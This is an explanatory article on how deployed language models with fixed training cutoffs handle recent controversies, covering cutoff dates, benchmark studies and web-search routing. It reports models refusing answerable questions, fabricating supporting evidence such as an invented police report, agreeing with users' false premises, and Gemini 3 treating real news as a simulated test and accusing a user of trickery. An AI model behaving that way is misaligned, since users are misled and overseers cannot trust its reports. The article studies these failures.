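# How deployed AI models handle controversies that arise after their training cutoff

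## What a frozen model can and cannot know

A large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini, is a program that generates text using billions of numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers through training, in which software gradually adjusts them until the model predicts an enormous collection of text well. Once a company puts the model into service, the parameters normally stay fixed, and the model is then called a frozen model. People may question it for a year or two, but events during that time do not change what it learned in training.

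A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which it has little or no training data. A post-cutoff controversy is an event, a dispute or a change in a person's standing that became contested after that date. People tend to ask about these controversies while they are in the news, when the model's parameters contain no information about them or only outdated information.

### Why companies do not retrain every day

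Anthropic (2026), in its Transparency Hub's model reports, describes the steps in developing Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model from September 2026. The company gathers text from the public internet, public and private datasets, and other models, then filters it and removes duplicates. Pretraining on this text gives the model its language and most of its facts. Post-training then turns it into an assistant with the manners and values the company wants, and the company tests it after that.

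Companies update their models in batches, one release at a time, so events that happen between releases are missing from a deployed model's training. Daily retraining is impractical because pretraining a leading model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Some developers instead train a finished model a little further on fresh text, but a handful of articles about a recent event seldom produces dependable recall, and the extra training can disturb abilities the model already had. Each new version also needs testing. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic ran 1,350 pairs of politically opposed requests, about 4,100 simulated sessions that another model reviewed for misleading behaviour, factual questions on 41 subjects, and assessments of whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Strictly speaking, a model that changed every day would need all of these tests every day.

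### Two dates for one model

"Knowledge cutoff" has two meanings, and companies do not always make clear which one they intend. The training data cutoff is the date of the most recent text the developer collected. The reliable cutoff is the date up to which the developer considers the model's knowledge complete enough to rely on, and it is often earlier. For Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, both released in May 2025, Anthropic gave a training data cutoff of March 2025 and a reliable cutoff of January 2025. The dates probably differ because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. By the time data collection ends, an event from two years earlier has produced follow-up reporting, court records, encyclopaedia entries and arguments about all of these, while an event from the final two weeks has produced only a few early reports.

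The dates given for a model's knowledge can differ by months. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model, in October 2025. Its system prompt, the instructions that Anthropic places before every conversation, is reproduced in Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) and gives the end of January 2025 as the reliable cutoff. Anthropic's customer help page, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, gives July 2025 as the end of the training data. Both can be true, because the reliable cutoff can be earlier than the end of the data.

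The Transparency Hub gives a third date for Haiku 4.5, February 2025, for both reliable knowledge and internet data. That date looks like an outlier, because the Hub's entry for the sister model Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists reliable knowledge to January 2025 and internet data to July 2025, the same two dates that Haiku 4.5 has in its prompt and on the help page.

Haiku 4.5 may have incomplete information about controversies that began between the two dates. If a dispute broke out in April 2025, the model's training data may include the accusation but not the reply, the inquiry or the retraction. A customer who read "July 2025" on the help page would reasonably expect more complete coverage.

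A model's cutoff can also vary by subject. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the model card for a September 2026 model, gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. Google probably trained an older base model further on newer material that covered only some subjects. The single cutoff date for such a model is a poor guide to whether it has caught up with any particular dispute.

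### How models age in use

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) gives the model's reliable cutoff as the end of May 2025. Anthropic released the model in February 2026, so it lacked about eight months of news at launch. The company was still revising the system prompt on 9 November 2026, more than seventeen months after the cutoff. According to the prompt, the model remains available because some people prefer it or want to finish work they began with it. Anthropic's retirement schedule, *Model deprecations*, states that the company will not retire the model before 5 February 2027, more than twenty months after the cutoff.

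Claude Fable 5.1 was more up to date at release than the earlier models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists June 2026 for both cutoffs and 1 September 2026 for the release, a gap of two months. It is odd that the two cutoffs coincide, because the record of recent weeks is usually thin. Either Anthropic now includes more data from the final months or it sets the cutoff less cautiously, and only tests of the model's answers could show which. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows changes in these prompts, noted in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) that the prompt gives Fable 5.1 its own cutoff and the current date, the two things it needs to work out how stale its knowledge is. Its knowledge will still age as the other models' did, since Anthropic does not plan to retire it before September 2027, fourteen months after its cutoff.

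Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *Models* lists 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, 18 May for GPT-6 Luna and 1 June for GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, whose cutoffs may be later. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November 2026, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks software lifetimes. Google has begun its Gemini 4 series. The table counts full months from the cutoff, or from the end of the month if a company names only a month.

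| Model | Cutoff | Release | Months missing at release | Months missing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | January 2025 (reliable) | October 2025 | 8 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2025 (reliable) | February 2026 | 8 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 2026 | 4 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | November 2026 | 4 | 5 |
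| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | September 2026 | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 1 June 2026 | October 2026 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026, in some domains January 2025 | September 2026 | 5, in some domains 19 | 8, in some domains 22 |

Newer models are mostly released closer to their training cutoffs. For Anthropic's models, the gap fell from eight months to between two and four, though not steadily, because Fable 5.2 has the same June 2026 cutoff as its predecessor and so had a gap two months longer at release. Google's *Gemini models* lists a January 2025 cutoff for a November 2025 version of Gemini 3 Pro, a gap of nine months. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the gap is five months in some domains and nineteen in others.

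The last column matters more to users than the one before it. Anthropic offers Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5.1 side by side, but Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge ends seventeen months earlier than Fable 5.1's. Anthropic promises at least sixty days' notice before it retires a public model. By early December 2026 it had given none for Haiku 4.5, so the model will stay on the company's own platforms until February 2027 at the earliest, two years past its reliable cutoff.

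Models sometimes remain available even after retirement. Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3, whose training data runs to August 2023, on 5 January 2026, but announced in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that paying subscribers would keep access to it. The company says it cannot do this for every model because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves.

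At any moment, a company is serving the public several frozen models with different training cutoffs. Users can switch models mid-conversation, so the Haiku 4.5 prompt includes a warning that earlier messages in the thread may correctly report a different cutoff.

### Four kinds of post-cutoff controversy

What goes wrong depends on what the model already contains about the matter.

Sometimes a model's training data contain nothing about a controversy because the event is too new. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the related Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later it suspended access to both to comply with export controls from the US Department of Commerce. Haiku 4.5's training data end in 2025, so its parameters cannot contain any trace of these events. Anthropic has since added a short account of them to the model's system prompt, which says that the model knows of the events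 "only from this notice".

A known person's status may also change after the cutoff. Claude Opus 3's training data end in August 2023, when Donald Trump was a former president and a candidate. He won the November 2024 election and took office again on 20 January 2025. Because his name is common in the data, a question about a recent decision by President Trump contains nothing unfamiliar to the model, which could easily assume the decision was made in his first term.

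Settled questions can also reopen after a model's cutoff. Until August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from models acting in ways it had not intended as very low. That month it raised the rating to low because, according to its model reports, newly disclosed incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The current Claude models all have a June 2026 cutoff, so they can at best recall the older rating. This is a small example, involving one company's judgement of its own products, but models can be out of date in the same way about a retracted scientific finding or an overturned conviction.

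A model's training data can also cover a dispute but miss its end. The Commerce Department lifted its export controls on 30 June 2026, and Anthropic restored access to the two models on 1 July. Fable 5.1's training data runs to June 2026, so any text about the dispute in that data will mostly describe the controls as in force. An answer from memory could therefore report the suspension as continuing.

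A new event is in one respect the easiest of the four kinds to handle, because an unfamiliar name or combination of names gives the model some sign that it lacks information. It can then abstain, either by declining to answer or by admitting that it does not know. The other three kinds give no such sign, because the model has an answer that was correct when its data ended. Users may find it hardest to notice an outdated answer about a dispute that has since ended, because a balanced account of two positions seems careful even when one of them has lost its support.

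The export controls example shows that the kind of gap in a model's knowledge depends on the model as well as the event. A correction for Haiku 4.5 has to explain the whole story, while one for Fable 5.1 mainly has to say how it ended.

### What a company can change without retraining

Around the frozen parameters a company can place several layers, each of which it can alter while the model stays as it is.

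- Web search is a form of retrieval: software fetches current documents and places them in the model's input before it answers, an option that Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list for the recent Gemini 4 Neon.
- The system prompt can hold general rules of caution for uncertain or contested matters, or a notice, meaning a short statement of fact about one event, like the one on the export controls.
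- A topic filter recognises a listed subject or name and blocks the answer, redirects the user or adds something to the reply.
- A classifier is a separate model that labels a message or an answer, for example as being about a listed topic, so that another part of the system can act on the label.

The system prompt of Opus 4.6 shows how quickly Anthropic can edit such a layer. The version of 30 October 2026 lists Fable 5.1 among the most recent public models, and the version of 9 November lists Fable 5.2. The underlying model is the same in both cases, and its training data ended before either Fable model existed. The prompt also describes reminders that Anthropic can attach to a conversation when a classifier detects a certain kind of content. It lists six, including ones on cyberattacks and intellectual property, but none on a subject in the news.

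Such instructions can have a sizeable effect on how a model handles contested subjects. When Anthropic tested Sonnet 5.5 on political requests through the API, which developers use to build the model into their own products, it had no added instructions and acknowledged other points of view in 41.4% of cases. On claude.ai, the company's own site, where the system prompt asks for even-handedness, it did so in 60.2%. Another Claude model graded the responses. The test covered political balance, not recent events, so it doesn't measure how well a prompt can make up for missing knowledge.

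The comparison also shows that these layers are part of the product, not the model. A developer who uses the API gets the frozen model without the prompt that Anthropic writes for claude.ai, and must add any notices separately. An organisation's administrator can also switch off search, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. Two people can therefore ask the same model the same question on the same day, one with search and a notice and the other with only training data from early 2025.

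## What a model says from memory alone

George Foreman, the former heavyweight boxing champion, died on 21 March 2025. If someone asks about him with search switched off, a model whose training data end in December 2024 may abstain, replying that it has no information after 2024. It may present outdated information as current, describing Foreman as a retired boxer in his seventies. It may invent a date and a cause of death. Or it may deny that he has died.

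The wording of the question affects which of these happens. "How old is George Foreman?" doesn't suggest that anything has changed, so an outdated answer is likely. "On what date did George Foreman die?" presupposes his death, so a model with no record of it has to supply a date, dispute the premise or answer that it lacks the information.

Outdated answers can be hard to spot. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B an indirect question about whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model cited older, less protective American standards and showed no uncertainty. The European Union had adopted 15 micrograms as its limit in February 2024.

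### Measuring where knowledge stops

LLMLagBench is a test to find the date when a model's knowledge of the news ends. Pęzik and colleagues, at the University of Lodz in Poland, sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, drafted about 8,400 questions from them. The researchers checked these by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week. They removed any question a person could have answered before the event, such as one about the date of a holiday. A typical question asks who died in a shooting outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024. The answer is Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare.

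Every model received every question, with instructions not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. DeepSeek-V3 compared each reply with the reference answer and gave 2 points for full agreement, 1 for partial agreement and 0 for none. It marked refusals and evasions in a separate pass. On 500 questions, its agreement with two human annotators was 0.81 and 0.83, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

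The next step was to put a model's scores in date order and look for changepoints, dates at which the average score shifts abruptly. The researchers used an algorithm called PELT, which cuts the sequence into segments and looks for the cuts that minimise

total cost = sum of the segments' costs + penalty × number of changepoints.

A segment's error measures how poorly a single average describes the scores in it, usually by adding up their squared distances from that average. Without the penalty, the best solution would give each score its own segment, so an extra changepoint has to reduce the total error by more than the penalty. A few lucky guesses after the cutoff therefore don't move the detected date, and a model may have two or three changepoints.

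| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Cutoff the model gave when asked | Measured drops | Refusals before the first drop | Refusals after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | November 2024 | October or November 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 6.5% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 5.9% | 32.2% |

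Grok 4 averaged 1.67 points out of 2 until November 2024, then dropped in two quick steps. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 and then to 0.05. GPT-OSS-120B, whose parameters anyone can download, averaged only 0.72 at first and 0.19 afterwards.

The refusal rates matter most for controversies, because they show how often a model abstains when it should. Sonnet 4 nearly always did. GPT-OSS-120B attempted about two thirds of the questions after its cutoff, and if its refusals scored nothing, those attempts averaged less than 0.3 points out of 2. Most were wrong, despite an instruction not to speculate. Ordinary users don't give that instruction, so all three models probably abstain less in everyday use than they did here. Abstaining also has a downside, since Sonnet 4 refused more than a quarter of the questions even for the period it covered best.

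Sonnet 4's drop in December 2024 fits Anthropic's reliable cutoff of January 2025. The drop in February 2023 is harder to explain. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic trained the model on data up to early 2023 and later added a smaller selection of newer text. But at least a dozen models from nine companies show a drop in that same month, which is unlikely if it resulted from their separate training schedules. The companies may have relied on a common source of web text that had less text from after that point. The questions may also get harder there, though Grok 4's steady score makes this less likely. In any case, a model like Sonnet 4 can be badly informed about a dispute from the summer of 2023, well before its stated cutoff.

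The researchers also conclude that smaller models are more prone to inventing answers about recent events. Google's Gemma 3 fits this, since its 4-billion-parameter version refused 13% of questions after its cutoff and its 27-billion-parameter version refused 46%. Their other results fit it poorly, with 8-billion-parameter models from Mistral and Meta refusing 92% and 81%. Post-training probably matters more than size. Mistral Small 3.2 refused nearly every question about 2025, but a Polish model made by training it further attempted many more of the questions after its cutoff, and scored zero on 81% of them.

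### What models report about their own knowledge

All three models in the table gave a cutoff earlier than the one their developers state. GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, which was the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, so it may have repeated a date common in older chatbot transcripts.

These models date from 2025, and newer measurements are scarce. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides one, published at the end of October, but the four leading models in it, including GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, also date from 2025 or earlier. Neither set of results covers the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models, which may behave differently.

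Qian and colleagues tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, such as monthly inflation, share prices and interest-rate decisions. In one version of each question, the model had to pick the right value from a short list. In another, it had to pick a value together with a statement that it knew the answer or was guessing. They measured accuracy on 1,340 of the facts, leaving out the numerical ones that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. Random guessing would score about 27%.

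GPT-5 answered 76% of these questions correctly but said it knew the answer to only 38%. When it said it did not know, it was still right 61% of the time. Llama 3.3 had the opposite problem. Its accuracy fell to chance on facts from after mid-2021, but it still claimed to know facts from as late as early 2023. For recent controversies, this overconfidence is more dangerous than GPT-5's underconfidence.

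LLMLagBench puts the last drop for the same Llama model in September 2023, about two years later. The gap is probably due to the subject matter, since far more people write about a front-page story than about one month's exchange rate. A local or specialist dispute may well get as little coverage as the exchange rate, so a model's knowledge of it may end long before the advertised cutoff.

Whether a model claims to know something also depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers told GPT-5 to answer as if it were a given past date, the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy hardly changed. A model's "I know this" or "I don't know this" is therefore not a reliable guide to what its parameters contain.

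### Outdated facts and invented evidence

In *CANDY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked at the reasons models give as well as their verdicts. They collected about 20,000 true and false Chinese news claims from March 2017 to October 2024 and split them at each model's cutoff. Average accuracy fell from 77.3% on the older claims to 70.4% on the newer ones. The drop is modest, perhaps because models can judge many rumours by general plausibility alone.

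The explanations were worse than the verdicts. On a sample of 200 time-sensitive items for each model, the researchers found a 75% rate of statements that contradicted the facts, mostly because the models did not recognise that their knowledge was out of date. One answer, for example, named Joe Biden as the current president, the kind of error that a notice in the system prompt can correct. On claims from before their knowledge cutoff, the models mentioned the cutoff less than 30% of the time on average. A warning matters less for those claims, so the figure may understate how often models give one when it is needed.

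Fabrication was the most common fault among 4,891 flawed explanations, with 1,703 cases. One claim from August 2024 held that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. A model replied that this was not a rumour, citing a police report and saying the local government had confirmed the number of victims. Police had found that no such case occurred. The invented police report is more harmful than a bare "true" because it gives the reader a reason to stop checking.

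Reasoning at length before answering did not prevent fabrication. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-QwQ-Plus, which are built to reason this way, fabrication accounted for more than 40% of the flawed explanations on claims from after their cutoffs. Rephrasing claims as questions helped more. When the researchers did this with claims that had previously caused errors, fabrication by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell to 14%. Stating a claim as fact seems to make the model more likely to support it.

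### Assumptions inside a question

Users often build unstated beliefs into their questions. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested how models handle such questions, using the positions that German parties took before the European election of June 2024. They first asked the models directly whether a party held a position. Then they asked loaded questions, such as whether voters resented that the far-right party AfD did not favour permanent border controls. The AfD does favour them, so the question contains a false premise.

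Each model gave 2,646 answers to loaded questions. A good answer would correct the question's premise or admit to not knowing, and the researchers counted either as a rejection.

| Model | Accepted the false premise | Imprecise answer | Rejected it or admitted not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.4% | 20.5% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.1% | 25.5% | 10.4% |

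Models accept false premises partly because they don't know the facts. The researchers asked each model directly about every position six times, then grouped the loaded questions by how many of those answers were correct. When GPT-4o had answered correctly all six times, it rejected the false premise in all three attempts for 53% of the loaded questions. When it had answered correctly only two or three times, about what guessing would give, the most common result was acceptance in all three attempts, at 41%. GPT-4o should have admitted ignorance more often when it knew less, but it agreed with the false premise more often instead.

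Even with full knowledge, a model consistently corrected false premises only about half the time. The researchers compare this with the way people avoid contradicting one another to save face. GPT-4o answered 89.5% of direct questions correctly when the right answer was yes and 63.6% when it was no. It rejected false premises about the AfD more often than those about other parties, even where its knowledge was weak, so controversy itself may affect how often a model disagrees.

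The models came out in April and May 2024, and some of the party statements may be newer than their training data. This is useful for studying post-cutoff controversies, because a user who asks about last month's news puts a model in a similar position. But the analysis covers only false premises, so it can't show how often a model would wrongly correct a user whose premise is true.

That second error is just as important after a cutoff. A model whose data end in 2023 has no record of the real shooting of Brian Thompson or of the Jilin murders, which never happened. It will confirm the murders if it readily accepts what users assume, and deny the shooting if it readily objects.

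### Judging claims about unknown events

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined how GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model with an October 2023 cutoff, judges events it has no record of. They first asked the model what it could recall about 20 subjects that had been in the news after that date. It reported no reliable knowledge of eight of them, including the Paris Olympics, the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore and the 2024 meeting of the World Economic Forum in Davos.

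Another model, GPT-4o, wrote 800 false claims about the eight subjects. GPT-4o-mini then judged each claim true, false or uncertain, and chose one of four descriptions of the basis for its verdict:

| Stated basis | Claims | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No reliable basis | 398 | 2.31 |
| General knowledge of the topic | 370 | 4.36 |
| Resemblance to a known conspiracy story | 31 | not given |
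| Specific facts recalled from training | 1 | not given |

For nearly half of the claims, the model reported with high confidence that its general knowledge was enough to refute them. For example, it can reject a claim that the organisers of the 2024 Davos meeting implanted microchips in people without having read about the meeting. The model reported no basis for judging 55% to 63% of claims about the Olympics, the bridge and two other subjects, compared with 17% for Davos. The researchers connect the lower figure with the many conspiracy stories about the Forum from before the cutoff.

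These labels are the model's self-reports, and the work on economic facts shows how unreliable such reports can be. One of the eight subjects, Project 2025, is a conservative policy plan that the Heritage Foundation began in 2022, so some text about it must have existed before October 2023. The label "no reliable knowledge" may therefore understate what GPT-4o-mini contained.

All 800 claims were false, so rejecting them was always right. A related experiment added 40 true claims about the same subjects. GPT-4o-mini, answering in the role of various simulated American adults, rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7. The true claims averaged 4.03. False claims for which it had reported no basis averaged 3.75, only 0.28 points lower, while those for which it had reported general knowledge averaged 1.27 points lower than the true claims. General knowledge helps a model reject implausible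 false claims, but it helps little with false claims that could easily have been true.

### Why a model denies a real event

Judging by plausibility goes wrong when something implausible happens. A simplified calculation with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how:

odds after the message = odds before × (chance of such a message if the event happened ÷ chance of it if the event did not).

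Suppose a model's training data implies odds of 1 to 1,000 for some political upheaval. A user then mentions the upheaval, and such a message is ten times more likely if the event is real. The odds are still only 1 to 100, so the user is most probably mistaken, joking or testing the model. Language models don't literally do this calculation, but training rewards them for predicting what usually follows a given text, and a correction usually follows a wild claim.

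A report is weaker evidence when it resembles an old rumour. False reports of celebrity deaths, for example, circulate constantly. If people post such reports about as often when the celebrity is alive as when the celebrity has died, a new one hardly changes the odds that the death is real. The training data also probably contain articles debunking earlier hoaxes, and the model may repeat the debunking when the rumour comes true.

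In these cases the model usually misjudges both how likely the event was and how strongly the user's message supports it. Its starting odds reflect the world at the cutoff, and a year of later events may have made the upheaval unsurprising. The message is also better evidence than it looks, since people ask chatbots about startling news mainly when something startling has happened. These errors led some chatbots to deny the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, when users asked about it in January 2026. But a model can't accept every claim a user makes, because people who have fallen for a hoax ask about it just as soberly.

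Pęzik and colleagues warn that their automatic grader might even give a high score to a denial, such as a reply that Foreman is still alive in 2025, because the statement is reasonable given the model's training data.

### Disbelief about the date

Sometimes a model rejects the current date and so doubts anything recent. The best-known case involves Gemini 3, which Google released on 18 November 2025. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had access a day early and could not persuade the model that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model's training data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. It accused Karpathy of trickery. Once connected, it accepted the date, apologised and wrote that it had "a massive case of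 temporal shock". Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that other users then described similar arguments with language models, including some about who a country's leader was.

An earlier Gemini model had the same problem. In April 2025, a programmer reported in a thread on Google's developer forum, titled *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, that the model had attributed 2025 dates to a faulty clock on the user's computer. When challenged, the model apologised, then said that 3 April 2025 was about a year in the future.

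Research on smaller models may explain such half-corrections. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measures which year a model treats as current in two ways. The first asks the model for the current year. The second gives it the words "In 2027 there", with various years, and checks whether it continues with a past form such as "was" or with a present or future one such as "will". The model's grammar implies that the current year is the first one for which present and future forms outweigh past ones. In 13 models without post-training, the implied year fell within about ten months of the end of the training data on average.

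When the researchers stated a different year in the prompt, the direct answer changed to match in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by verb tense did so in only 1.7%. Further training on text with shifted dates made the verb tense match in only one of eight models. A model can thus repeat the correct date from its system prompt and still treat text about that year as text about the future. Most of what people write about future years is forecasts, plans and fiction, so a news report from after the cutoff may look like one of those. The experiments used models much smaller than Gemini 3, so applying this explanation to a model of that size is a guess.

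The guess fits what users saw in Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, which Google displays in summarised form. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that when the model was asked to edit a factual newsletter about recent events in AI, the summary described the text as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". In February 2026 a forum post, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, collected cases in which the model had current search results. It treated news of Donald Trump's second term as satire or an alternate reality. When asked about an episode of The Charlie Kirk Show that the vice president had hosted, it concluded that the search results were probably simulated and that it was being tested. The prompt stated the correct date, 12 February 2026, and the model treated this as further evidence of a test.

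These anecdotes don't show how common the problem is or whether Google's later models share it. According to the post, Gemini 3 Pro nearly always reached a reasonable answer after spending much of its reasoning treating the news as hypothetical.

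## Deciding when to search the web

A web search can correct many of the errors that a frozen model makes from memory, but chatbots answer most messages without one. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, collected conversations donated by 613 users of four chatbots. ChatGPT searched for about 6% of its replies and Claude for about 3%, though the share rose over time.

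Most of those messages probably needed no search, since people also ask chatbots for code, translations and edits. A missed search matters when the question is about news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots over 14 days on questions about current news. They answered 89% to 97% of questions correctly with search and 51% to 61% without it.

### From question to search

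Search routing is the automatic choice between answering from memory and searching first. It usually works like this:

1. The question reaches the company's software, which may screen it and decide how much computing power to spend on it.
2. The model receives the question together with the system prompt, which describes the search tool and often says when to use it.
3. The model generates either an answer or a search request containing a query.
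4. If it generates a request, software outside the model runs the search and adds the results to the model's input.
5. The model then answers or requests another search.

If the model doesn't search the web, it answers only from what it learned in training. Companies don't have their models search for every question because searches cost money and slow the reply. They don't disclose exactly how their systems decide when to search, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University.

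Outsiders have extracted and published OpenAI system prompts that include instructions on when to search the web. The prompt for GPT-5.3-chat, a model from March 2026, lists nine reasons to search, including news, unfamiliar names, requests to check a fact, and high-stakes subjects such as election results and government office-holders. The prompt for the older o4-mini tells the model to "err on the side of over-browsing".

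Amani and colleagues tested how much such instructions matter. They took the search instructions from three OpenAI models, gave each set to each model, and sent the same 1,000 user messages every time. The table shows how many messages led to a search.

| Model | With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions | With GPT-4.1-mini's instructions | With o4-mini's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 145 | 169 |
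| GPT-4.1-mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

Stricter instructions cut o4-mini's searches by a quarter, but even the instruction to over-browse barely changed how often GPT-5.3-chat searched. Most of the difference between the models must come from their training. A company that wants more searches during a fast-moving controversy can edit the prompt within minutes, but with some models this will have little effect.

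The differences between companies are just as large. On the same 1,000 messages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched 825 times, Grok-4.3 766 times and DeepSeek-v4-flash 584 times. These figures come from the API and may not hold for the chat apps. Half of the messages had triggered a search in ChatGPT when users first sent them, yet GPT-5.3-chat searched on only 140 of the 1,000. The original conversations may have involved other models, or users may have turned search on manually.

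### Signals that mislead the decision

Words such as "latest", "recent" or "2025" make a search more likely. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, measured this with 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' cutoffs as far as the researchers knew. One question asked which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Another 200 questions covered general knowledge and needed no search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for only two of those, so they were not searching indiscriminately. On the news questions, the wording made a clear difference:

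| Model | Searched when the question had a time word | Searched when it had none |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% |

The researchers looked for this pattern only after collecting the answers, and only 83 questions lacked a time word. Those questions may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, the gap is large for all three models, and it matters for controversies because people often ask about them without mentioning time. For example, a user might ask "Is this charity trustworthy?" a week after a scandal broke.

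Models sometimes fail to search even when a question contains a time word such as "currently." Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, wrote 288 questions about facts that had changed after the models' cutoffs, such as who currently runs a company. In tests from August 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for 93.9% of them and GPT-5 mini for 87.5%, with GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in between. Every answer given without a search was wrong, including 36 from GPT-5 mini.

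The same model made 844 searches for 783 of Kale's other questions, whose answers all predated its cutoff. It searched far less often on Pathirage and Srijomkwan's general-knowledge questions. Kale's older questions were obscure enough that GPT-5 mini got only about half of them right from memory, so it may have searched because they were difficult. But nearly all of them also mentioned a date or period, which may have prompted searches that a question about a recent event would not prompt without a date.

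Some models abstain when they could search. Mistral Small completed 191 news questions. It did not search on 152 of them, and on 90 of those 152 it chose the option "not enough information". This was partly because its instructions limited searching to current information or obscure facts it did not know. Abstaining is better than inventing an answer, but the user learns nothing about an event that a search would probably have found.

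A premise that looks false is a more troublesome signal, because a model that is likely to deny an event is less likely to search for it. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports that language models do not reliably distinguish improbable events from impossible ones. The models seem to rely on how typical an event is and how closely the words in its description are related.

Searching the web helps whether a claim is true or false, because the model checks the claim before accepting or rejecting it. Training models to object more often would help them reject false claims, but it would also lead them to deny real events. Models already vary widely in how often they object. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) found that a GPT model rejected 84% of false assumptions in users' messages, while a Mistral model rejected only 2%.

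None of the three sets of OpenAI instructions tells the model to search when a user's premise contradicts its memory. GPT-4.1-mini's set comes closest, with a rule to search whenever the model would otherwise refuse to answer because its knowledge might be out of date. That rule doesn't apply when the model would confidently deny the premise instead of refusing.

A model can also be wrong about the current date. Van Adrichem and colleagues point out that naming Pyeongchang as the most recent host of the Winter Olympics implies that the year is between 2018 and 2021. If a model treats the end of its training data as the present, its knowledge seems current and a search seems unnecessary.

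### How well models judge their own need

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, give a way to score these decisions. A model answers each question once without search and once with it. The benefit of searching is then

benefit = score with search − score without search,

where scores run from 0 to 1. A search is worthwhile when the benefit exceeds its cost. The researchers then let the model choose for itself and compare its choices with the best ones in hindsight.

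One test used 500 requests to describe people, products and other things that users had mentioned in real chats. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 when it always searched. When it could decide whether to search, it did so 32% of the time and again scored 0.85. With the best choices in hindsight, it would have searched 39% of the time and scored 0.94. GPT-5.5 therefore searched nearly as often as it should have, but often for the wrong requests.

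The target score of 0.94 is somewhat inflated. GPT-5.5's answers vary from one run to the next, and the hindsight method always picks the better of two, so part of its advantage is luck. Other models did badly by a simpler standard. Mistral Small 3.1 never searched and scored 0.70, but it would have scored 0.83 by always searching.

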